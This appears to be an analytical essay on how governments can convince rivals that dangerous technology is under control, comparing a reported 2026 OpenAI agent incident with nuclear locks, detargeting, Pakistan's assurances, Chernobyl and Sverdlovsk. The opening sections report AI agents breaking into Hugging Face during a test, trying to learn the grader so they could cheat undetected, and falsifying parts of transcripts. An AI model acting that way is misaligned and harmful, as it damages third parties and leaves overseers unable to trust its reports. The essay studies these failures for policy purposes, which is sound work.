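Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they complained that these were incomplete, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set.

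They then checked whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. A rival would find this sort of test more persuasive than an assurance, because a developer that had quietly removed the worst transcripts would probably have failed it.

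The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned remedies would prevent another incident. A rival deciding whether to fear the next model would care most about these matters. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

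OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

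The evidence itself may also be unreliable. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. It accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, but the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Agents in the incident had also falsified small parts of more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were easy to spot. A government that hands over records of a misbehaving AI system may have to show that the system has not tampered with them.

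### How Beijing responded

Two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, the Japanese-language service of People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026). The headline describes the event as an unprecedented case of runaway AI that a Chinese-made AI helped to bring under control, and the article opens with a comparison to the film *The Terminator*. OpenAI's admission thus gave a rival's official press a story about American failure and Chinese competence, though the story is weak evidence of what Chinese officials concluded in private.

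Chinese officials responded more directly to a warning from another developer. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that AI development should slow down, and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

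A developer that says its industry may lose control of its products is normally speaking against its own interest. But Amodei paired this warning with a demand that would hurt China, so Beijing could treat it as a pretext for containment. President Trump also rejected calls for a slowdown as a conspiracy that could let China overtake the United States, so a rival could not assume that the American government shared the developer's alarm.

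### Admissions against interest

People tend to believe a confession because nobody would invent one, but it is weaker evidence of the confessor's honesty if the facts would have come out anyway. Even a secretive developer would probably admit to an intrusion that the victim had already discovered and might trace. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or secretive, and that a candid developer would certainly admit the intrusion while a secretive one would do so 80 per cent of the time. The admission should then raise the rival's confidence that the developer is candid only from 50 to 56 per cent.

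An admission of something outsiders would not have found is worth much more. If a candid developer would disclose an ignored internal warning 90 per cent of the time and a secretive one 10 per cent, disclosing it should raise a rival's confidence that the developer is candid from 50 to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but by this reasoning OpenAI gained more credit for describing the ignored alert in August than for accepting responsibility in July. The company also dated the agents' behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, it called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

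Admitting a safety problem makes a developer look more honest but its AI systems look less controlled. A rival that fears an accident may become more afraid, and the state benefits from its candour only later, when it reports good news or no news. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year. If a developer that reports 90 per cent of its incidents reports none that year, the rival should put the chance that one happened at about 6 per cent. If the developer reports only 10 per cent of its incidents and reports none, the rival's estimate should fall only to about 38 per cent.

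This assumes the developer notices its own incidents. OpenAI missed this one for a week, and a sincere developer with poor monitoring will have many years in which it reports no incidents.

Confessions can also be selective. A government might admit to errors by its staff to protect the reputation of its technology, as the Soviet Union did in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. OpenAI's report makes admissions, but it also makes claims that are hard to check, including that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. METR's investigators thought that filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not assess this. A rival should not treat honest admissions as evidence that the repairs work.

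### Outside investigators

Outside investigators can find errors in an owner's account of its system. Early coverage of the intrusion, including by Fortune (2026), described the agents as looking for the answers to their test. METR's report found that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat without being caught. This finding is less comfortable for OpenAI, because agents that try to deceive a grader are harder to trust when they pass other tests. The rest of the investigation is more credible because OpenAI allowed this finding to be published.

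But METR had to ask for records that an accident investigator with legal powers could have demanded. An investigator can also be independent of a company without being independent of its country. Chinese officials who see American firms as an extension of the state might see American non-profit groups that work inside them the same way. Investigators from a neutral country would be more convincing, and the rival's own experts more convincing still, but using them would give less friendly people access to the laboratory. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off.

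Governments could reduce the harm from disclosure by confidentially giving each other details too sensitive to publish, perhaps through the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Rivals would still learn the secrets, but terrorists and competing companies would not.

### Agreement with what the rival already knows

A rival will believe a report more readily if it matches the rival's own intelligence. A civilian parallel is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face says it cut the agents off from its systems on 13 July, and the transcripts that METR examined inside OpenAI show the same thing. OpenAI could not have faked that match without the victim's help.

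Detail is useful here because the demonstrating state does not know what the rival's spies have seen. If the rival can check one statement in five, a report with a single false statement has an 80 per cent chance of going unchallenged. A report with ten false statements has only about an 11 per cent chance, assuming the rival's ability to check one statement is unrelated to its ability to check another. A dishonest government would therefore keep its report short and vague. An honest one can distinguish itself by giving dates, numbers and names, although these details also reveal the most.

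A rival that catches a lie may keep quiet about it. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Carnegie and Carson on states that have evidence of cheating but would lose their ability to detect it again if they revealed how they knew. The demonstrating state might then keep publishing false reports, thinking its rival believed them.

Spies are also better at finding things than at confirming their absence. Before the Iraq war, American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence of weapons programmes did not reassure them. A rival that found no sign of runaway AI in a foreign laboratory could reason the same way.

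### The rival's own tests

A rival that can test a model itself doesn't have to take anyone's word about it. Testing is easiest when the developer releases the weights, because the rival can then run the model on its own computers, ask it anything and keep the questions secret. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, and The Korea Times notes that Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek's models and reported that they were much more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

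The American government has good reason to trust that result because its own staff produced it. Others may not, because the agency that ran the test wants American models to sell. A favourable result would be more persuasive to third countries, since praising the safety of a Chinese model would go against the American agency's interest.

However, releasing weights is an awkward way to demonstrate control, because the developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, and anyone can remove its safeguards. A developer that offers the model only through its own service keeps that control, but a rival then has to trust that the service runs the same model for everyone and does not treat suspected government testers differently.

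Tests of released models also cover the systems that a rival has least reason to fear. The internal model that did about 95 per cent of the work in the Hugging Face intrusion was never for sale, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI later encrypted the model and restricted access, so METR's investigators could not query it even on site. A Chinese agency that had tested every product OpenAI sold in June could not have examined that model or the staff who decided that an alert was no reason to stop.

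## Attempts to show control of nuclear weapons

Governments with nuclear weapons have also tried to convince outsiders that a dangerous technology was under control without letting them examine it closely. In 1962 the United States publicly described the locks on some of its bombs, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. The American and Russian presidents later agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, though neither side could tell whether the other had done so. In the years after 2001, Pakistan assured the United States that terrorists could not get its weapons.

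### Locks on American weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) traces the idea to worries about American weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft ready to take off at short notice. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases and recommended electronic devices to improve custody and command.

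President Kennedy agreed. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered suitable devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo a week earlier on what the locks could do. Wiesner listed four possible aims:

- to stop a deranged individual from using a weapon
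- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or in battle
- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner expected the locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. He left the legal question aside. He wrote that the locks could not fully protect a seized weapon, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tried to bypass the lock. He also had no lock to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough to deploy close to the front.

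That December, the United States publicly disclosed the locks when John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. He wanted Moscow to believe that no American soldier or NATO ally could start a nuclear war alone. This mattered to the Soviet government because it dreaded West German access to nuclear weapons. American officials also hoped that the Soviet Union would install similar controls, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

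The speech revealed little that an enemy could use, because someone who knew that the weapons had locks would still have to open them. The United States kept secret the codes, the circuits and Wiesner's list of what the locks could not do.

But it also kept secret who held the codes, so Moscow could not tell how much control the locks provided. Wiesner explained that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, headquarters could release them to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready to use, and as loosely controlled, as it had been without the lock. A Soviet spy who photographed a lock on a bomb in Germany would have confirmed McNaughton's account without learning whether Washington or the custodian held the code.

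### What the locks changed

The Soviet Union does not seem to have copied the locks quickly. Podvig (2025), who studies Russia's nuclear forces, writes that early Soviet weapons relied on orders containing authorisation codes, which units checked against codes the General Staff had given them in advance. Devices that physically blocked a weapon came "much later". In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair (1997) told Congress that Soviet tactical weapons built before the early 1980s, about twenty years after the speech, lacked such locks.

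But a country can control its weapons without locks. The Soviet Union kept the warheads for its early missiles in storage, which probably made them harder to misuse than an American bomb already attached to an aircraft. Soviet officials who heard McNaughton could reasonably have concluded that the Americans had a problem with their allies that the Soviet Union did not have.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use as it thought necessary, but neither gave the other a right to inspect them. American openness may have helped make the agreement possible, but there is little public evidence that it led the Soviet Union to install any particular lock on its weapons.

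American controls were also weaker than the speech suggested. According to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials were still waiting in August 1963 for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put PALs on the Minuteman, the country's main land-based missile. In 1981, just over half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, believed he had personally ensured that the Minuteman missiles had locks. Decades later Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told him that the locks had been there but everyone had known the combination, supposedly eight zeros. McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged", according to Blair's account, which is reproduced in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?*.

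In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) objects that Blair confused PALs with other systems for controlling the use of weapons. The US Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman launch. But if Blair was right, the secretary of defense could have given Moscow a false assurance and still passed a lie detector test, because he believed it. A government could likewise sincerely believe that it has control of its AI systems and be wrong.

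### Sharing a lock with a rival

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals and not others. He argues that the answer depends largely on how complicated the technology is. A government can share a simple lock by explaining the idea, as McNaughton did, and let the rival's engineers design their own. More advanced locks are built deep into a weapon, so explaining them may reveal how the weapon itself works. Passing on the practical knowledge to build one also takes long contact between specialists who trust each other.

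American and Russian weapons scientists built up some of that trust and worked together on nuclear security in the 1990s. China asked the United States for help with PALs early in the same decade. The Clinton administration presumably wanted Chinese weapons to have better locks, but it refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design.

The same difficulty arose with Pakistan, and both sides had more reason to worry, the United States about Pakistan's weapons and Pakistan about the United States.

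### Pakistan's assurances after 2001

Weeks before the attacks of September 2001, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a retired Pakistani nuclear scientist, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. In 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. American officials therefore feared that militants might steal one of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, or that somebody inside the nuclear programme might help them.

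Pakistan wanted the United States to believe that neither could happen. It also needed its main rival, India, to believe that the weapons would survive an attack and be ready for use. These aims conflicted, because a warhead stored apart from its missile, in a locked vault at a well-known location, is easy to guard but slow to use and easy to bomb.

The Strategic Plans Division, the military organisation that runs Pakistan's arsenal, was responsible for reassuring outsiders. Its long-serving head, General Khalid Kidwai, and his staff briefed American officials, visiting academics and journalists on the chain of command. They said that the weapons had coded locks and that no one person could use one, and they described a staff screening programme modelled partly on the American one. David Sanger (2009), in *Obama's Worst Pakistan Nightmare*, reported Kidwai's estimate that about 2,000 people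 in the nuclear complex had critical knowledge. Kidwai argued that a country able to build nuclear weapons could also be trusted to make them safe. This does not follow, since Khan had been very good at helping Pakistan build them but had also sold nuclear technology to other countries.

Pakistan would not say where the weapons were or let outsiders inspect the locks. A visitor could confirm that the Strategic Plans Division existed and had knowledgeable officers and written procedures. But the briefings did not let the visitor test whether a warhead would stay inert without its code, or whether the screening would have caught someone like Mahmood.

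The United States tried to help anyway. David Sanger and William Broad (2007) revealed in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* that it had spent almost 100 million dollars on the effort since 2001. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material and training for Pakistani guards, but not for PALs. American lawyers thought that the law forbade sharing them, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock, though meant to prove to Washington that Pakistan controlled its weapons, might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable them.

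Sanger and Broad also reported that Pakistan was often reluctant to show American officials how or where it used the equipment, because this would have revealed where the weapons were. The United States therefore knew what equipment it had paid for, but did not know how much safer the equipment had made the arsenal.

### Fear of seizure

Pakistan was secretive about its nuclear weapons partly because its officers thought the United States might try to take them, and they had grounds for thinking so. At her 2005 confirmation hearing as secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice was asked what would happen to the arsenal if Islamists overthrew the government. She replied that the administration had noted the problem and was prepared to try to deal with it. Seymour Hersh had reported in *Watching the Warheads* (2001) that an American special forces unit was training to slip into Pakistan and remove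 or disable warheads. In *The Ally From Hell* (2011), Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder described much more extensive plans for a crisis in which Pakistan lost control of its weapons. Most of this comes from unnamed officials, but Pakistani planners could not safely assume that no such plans existed.

The trade-off between transparency and security was unusually harsh because the state asking for reassurance was also planning a raid. An inspector who confirmed that a warhead was in a guarded bunker would also have learned where the bunker was and how it was protected, which would have been useful in a raid.

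Pakistan therefore relied on moving and hiding its weapons. In *Pakistan Moves Nuclear Weapons* (2001), Molly Moore and Kamran Khan reported that President Pervez Musharraf had ordered the arsenal moved to at least six secret new locations after the September 11 attacks. Goldberg and Ambinder reported that the Strategic Plans Division often moved nuclear material, and sometimes weapons, in ordinary-looking vans in normal traffic, with no visible escort. An armoured convoy would have been safer against thieves but easier for American satellites to follow. They also reported that the division moved the weapons more often after American commandos flew into Pakistan undetected and killed bin Laden in May 2011.

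If the report is accurate, the United States prepared to seize Pakistan's nuclear weapons because terrorists might steal them, and Pakistan responded by moving the weapons around in vans, which would have made them easier to steal. That would have made sense only if Pakistan's generals thought an American raid was a greater danger than theft.

Pakistan rejected the report, and nobody has publicly confirmed it with physical evidence. Secrecy about the weapons' locations also helps protect them from terrorists. It gives less protection against insiders who know the locations, and insiders were one of the two things the United States feared. So it is plausible that concealment made custody worse, but there is little public evidence for it.

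Judging by American behaviour, the briefings seem to have produced more politeness than trust. President Obama said in 2009 that he was confident the arsenal would stay out of militant hands, but the planning described by Goldberg and Ambinder continued. Within days of their article, Pakistan's military announced that it was training 8,000 more people to protect the arsenal. This looks like a response to foreign doubts, though the military may have already planned it. In 2022, after two decades of assurances, President Biden called Pakistan perhaps one of the most dangerous countries in the world because it had nuclear weapons "without any cohesion".

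### The agreement to stop aiming missiles

In the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic nuclear missiles would no longer be aimed at any target. They said that for the first time in nearly half a century the two countries would not operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries. Britain made a similar arrangement with Russia a month after the declaration.

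The declaration included no way to check compliance. According to The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, some Russian military and political analysts had objected beforehand that nobody could verify the change and that either side could quickly undo it.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four types of US strategic missile held no targeting information after the change. The computers on the fourth, the Minuteman III, needed a constant reference point, so the Air Force set them to target open ocean. Russia put its missiles on what its military called a "zero flight plan".

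Russia may have had very little to detarget. Just after the deadline, the Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer noted in The Moscow Times article *Strategic Detargeting* that Soviet planners had needed to prepare for wars with four different nuclear powers. They had therefore apparently built missiles that received their targets along with the order to launch.

### How quickly the targets could return

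Blair gave the most damaging estimate of how quickly missiles could be re-aimed. He told Congress in 1997 that Russian missiles still had their wartime targets in memory, and that the General Staff could use a computer network called Signal-A to re-aim all the missiles in silos at the United States in ten seconds. That was roughly one per cent of the 15 minutes or so that Russian procedures allowed for detecting an attack and responding. He said that the United States could re-aim its own missiles just as quickly.

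Other, less precise estimates were no more reassuring. FAS put the retargeting time at "seconds to minutes". Experts quoted by the Minnesota Daily said that either side could aim at the other's cities again within minutes in a crisis. Felgenhauer thought that the Minuteman III would take a while to retarget, but he did not suggest that the delay would prevent a deliberate war.

Because missiles could be retargeted so quickly, inspection would hardly have helped. An American officer at a Russian launch console could have correctly reported that a missile had no target, but the report could have been out of date seconds later. Inspection would have been useful only if the agreement had required a step that was slow to reverse, such as taking the warheads off the missiles. Yeltsin appeared to promise this to NATO in 1997, but his aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would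 stop targeting NATO members (Arms Control Association, *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*, 1997).

The agreement did not change how Russia prepared for war either. In January 1995, eight months after the deadline, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack. Blair recounts that the alarm put strategic forces on alert and led to an emergency conference that included Yeltsin. Russia was still prepared to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any incoming missile had landed.

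### Whether the agreement was worth having

Supporters argued that the agreement made an accident less dangerous, since a missile launched by mistake would not hit a city. Felgenhauer accepted this, although he thought the agreement did nothing about deliberate war. With Russia in turmoil, he wrote, it was better not to have weapons aimed at the United States in case the government lost control of one.

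Blair agreed only about American missiles. He said a Minuteman launched by mistake would land in the ocean, but a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. If he was right, the agreement protected Russians from an American accident but did not protect Americans from a Russian one. It would still have been worth keeping, because it required almost nothing of either side and a stray missile could have started a war.

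Defenders of detargeting also made a political argument, that it demonstrated how far relations had improved. Mike McCurry, Clinton's press secretary, called it "a confidence-building measure" in 1997. Either country could promise to detarget while giving up almost nothing, so the promise proved little to an intelligence agency. But a symbol can still help two presidents who want to reduce their forces make their case to generals and voters.

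Pledges to stop aiming missiles lost symbolic value as they were repeated. In June 1998 the United States and China announced that they too would stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. A week later, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*, reporters at the Pentagon were told that American forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The promise to China therefore required no change on the American side.

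Russia gave the United States a more useful kind of reassurance in October 1997, when it let General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American strategic forces, into a nuclear weapons storage site. Earlier that year, Russia's defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, had told his American counterpart, William Cohen, that Russian nuclear weapons were as secure as American ones. Cohen asked whether Sergeyev could show this to Habiger. Habiger was the first foreigner to enter such a site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Security of the Russian Nukes*.

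When Habiger visited a Russian nuclear storage site, he could see fences, guards and procedures, which no declaration about targets could have shown him. The visit could reassure him about theft from that bunker, but Russia had agreed to it in advance, and seeing one site could not resolve wider worries about Russian weapons. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States published an account of a CIA report which warned that poor maintenance had weakened or disabled technical safeguards on those weapons. Some submarine crews might have been able to launch their missiles without codes from Moscow, a risk that a visit to a storage bunker could not rule out.

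### Why AI is harder to show

A nuclear lock is a physical device whose builders know how it works, so Wiesner could tell Kennedy which dangers the locks would and would not stop. An engineer can take a lock apart, try to defeat it, and fit the same design to many other weapons. Nobody can yet inspect an AI model's weights and say which instructions it will refuse to obey.

PALs also need to stop only people, such as soldiers, thieves and allies, because a bomb does nothing to open its own lock. Some AI safeguards restrict people too, such as a rule that two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights, and a government could describe them to a rival much as McNaughton described PALs. But such a rule would not show whether the model does what its operators want once they start using it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test that OpenAI's staff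 had authorised.

Another advantage of the lock was that Moscow could copy it without getting a better bomb. AI may not offer the same advantage, because techniques that make a system follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of PALs to argue that contact between American and Chinese experts now could make cooperation possible later. But it warns that the United States might improve China's AI capabilities while trying to make Chinese AI safer, and suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than giving technical help.

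Many promises about AI would resemble the 1994 agreement more than a lock. A developer might tell a rival government that it had barred a model from the open internet, or had switched on a filter that blocks cyberattacks. An employee could change these settings about as fast as Signal-A could re-aim a missile. The settings might still prevent an accident, as the ocean targets did for American missiles, but only while the developer leaves them on and the model does not find a way around them.

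## Soviet accident reports that outsiders could not check

In the 1980s the Soviet Union twice had to explain a disaster to foreigners. In August 1986 its scientists told a meeting in Vienna how a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station had exploded. In 1988 its doctors told American audiences that tainted meat had caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. Both accounts were detailed and somewhat embarrassing, and they impressed well-qualified people who could not examine the records. But the Chernobyl account left out a dangerous fault in the reactor's shutdown system, and the Sverdlovsk account was wrong about the cause.

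### From silence to candour

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after fallout had set off alarms at a nuclear power station in Sweden. Its leaders soon knew how serious the accident was. According to the National Security Archive's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986), the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov warned them that melting fuel could reach a pool of water under the reactor and cause a catastrophe.

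By 9 May 1986, when the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Moscow, the Soviet Union was willing to share information about the Chernobyl accident. More than 500 experts from 62 countries came to Vienna in late August to hear it. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986) records that they filled two rooms, and that those in one room watched on closed-circuit television.

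The Soviet delegates' report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), traced the last minutes before the accident almost second by second. The staff had been testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The Soviet experts wrote that the safety section of the test plan was a formality and that the engineer in charge was not a reactor specialist. They said the staff had switched off the emergency cooling system, blocked automatic shutdowns and carried on after a printout showed that they should stop at once. They also conceded weaknesses in the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. For instance, its power could rise when more of its cooling water turned to steam.

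The Soviet report on Chernobyl was well received. Experts who had seen the full 382 pages told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that it seemed relatively thorough and frank, in contrast with the earlier secrecy. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called it very frank. In a summary for UKAEA, Britain's atomic energy authority, Gittus wrote that "a satisfactory working knowledge and understanding of the accident" had emerged. The delegates probably benefited from low expectations after the Soviet silence in April, and their audience could not check the report against the files in Moscow.

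Western nuclear experts also had a reason to like the explanation. A writer in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International later noted that these experts needed to reassure the public at home, and that they endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error while stressing how different their own reactors were.

Some outsiders still blamed the design. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's electricity generating board, said that a British review in 1977 had found fundamental defects in this kind of reactor, and that at Chernobyl "the designer failed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the Soviet delegates themselves spoke of major design deficiencies. The Soviet Union admitted that the reactor was badly designed but hid one particular defect.

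The IAEA's safety advisers took about a week to write the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, relying on Soviet documents and discussions with Soviet experts. They blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. They warned that such quick work was unlikely to be right in every detail. But they had no independent evidence of what the rules at Chernobyl were, and six years later they admitted that they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to come up with others.

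### The fault in the shutdown system

To stop the reactor, operators lowered rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled such a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod started back down, the graphite pushed that water aside. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, the reaction at the bottom of the core could briefly speed up. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a "scram", and they call this effect a "positive scram".

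On the night of the accident, almost all the control rods were out. The Soviet experts reported in Vienna that the shift foreman ordered an emergency shutdown at 1:23:40 and that people outside saw two explosions at about 1:24. They wrote that the rods acted fast enough "to compensate for positive reactivity effects", meaning effects that speed up the reaction. They did not mention that the shutdown could have contributed to the explosions.

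Soviet engineers had discovered the positive scram in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The IAEA safety advisers' revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), says that the chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes but did not make them. In an annex, a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg says that reports to the government's investigators had identified some of the design defects by early June 1986, but that the papers for Vienna left those defects out.

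On 3 July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, also told the country's leaders in the Politburo of "serious flaws in the design of the reactor", though he considered the staff's mistakes the main cause, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986). Savranskaya's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2020) reports that he also called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous". It is less clear how much each delegate in Vienna knew about the rods.

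The Soviet Union had brought 15 RBMKs into operation and hoped to restart two of Chernobyl's undamaged reactors within months. Running them would have been easier to justify if the staff were to blame, because a defect in the emergency shutdown would have been a problem at every RBMK plant.

### How the data gave the fault away

The delegates had handed over enough data for others to find what they had left out. Analysts simulated the accident using the Vienna figures on rod positions and power distribution. These figures implied a weaker effect from boiling, and some analysts could not make the simulated power rise as the Soviet scientists said it had. They looked for another contribution to the surge and found that a positive scram would be enough. The idea apparently first appeared publicly in Western work.

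Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987, but the Soviet report to that conference still blamed the staff. Shteynberg's commission rejected that account in 1991, and the IAEA's advisers revised their own in 1992. Several of the actions they had listed as violations in 1986 turned out not to have broken any rules.

| | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
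| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | Safety procedures forbade it | Nothing forbade it; the advisers had relied on Soviet experts who told them otherwise |
| Switching off emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer could allow it, and did |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown when both turbines stopped | A violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
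| Leaving too few rods in the core | A violation | Also a violation, but more dangerous than the advisers had realised |
| Design of the rods | Not identified as a cause | Probably a decisive contributory factor |

The advisers still thought it reprehensible that the operators had changed the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unplanned state. They cautioned that nobody may ever know for certain whether the rods finally triggered the accident. A critic in Nuclear Engineering International argued that the advisers were still wrong about the temperature of the cooling water.

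Shteynberg's commission also pointed out that the repairs did not match the explanation. After the accident, Soviet engineers replaced the rods with a new design, cut the time needed to insert them fully from 18 seconds to 12, and added a faster emergency system. They would hardly have needed to do so much if the staff alone had been at fault. A rival that reads an accident report can make the same comparison if it can find out what the other state repaired.

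### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. When the news reached the West in 1980, American officials said that the victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory. Such a leak would have suggested a breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet journals instead reported that people had caught the disease from infected livestock, mostly by eating the meat.

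Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had asked to visit Sverdlovsk but had not been allowed to go. Meselson (1986), *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, describes how he tried again in 1986 through the head of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring together scientists from rival countries. The Soviet government invited him only to Moscow, where he met four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak.

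Two of the doctors came to the United States in 1988 and spoke to private and government specialists. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. All 64 people who died had the intestinal form. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) write in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the four of them who attended thought the visitors' case was plausible but needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infection.

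The American government did not change its mind, and it was right about where the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from. Meselson had some reason to distrust the government, though, because he had helped to show that "yellow rain", which it had called a Soviet-backed toxin weapon, was bee droppings. In September 1988 the Federation of American Scientists published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* together with a call for both countries to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

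### Mapping the victims

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the team obtained a Russian government list, compiled from KGB files, of 68 dead whose families were due compensation. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families. Everybody welcomed the interviewers, Meselson told Brickley in *Matthew Meselson*.

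The team knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, and worked out where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. For 60 of them, that was within a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19, the military laboratory, to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. If the meat had been to blame, the human victims should instead have been scattered among the people who ate it.

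The team concluded that the spores had escaped on Monday 2 April. Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes next to the laboratory, and those classes began that day. The first people fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and it seldom did so again that month. The team estimated that the escaped spores could have weighed as little as a few milligrams and probably weighed less than a gram.

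One objection was that a leak should have infected far more people close to the laboratory. The team calculated that the dose in the middle of the cloud would have fallen 40-fold between 300 metres and three kilometres downwind. But the cloud widened as it travelled, so the total dose across its width would have fallen only fourfold.

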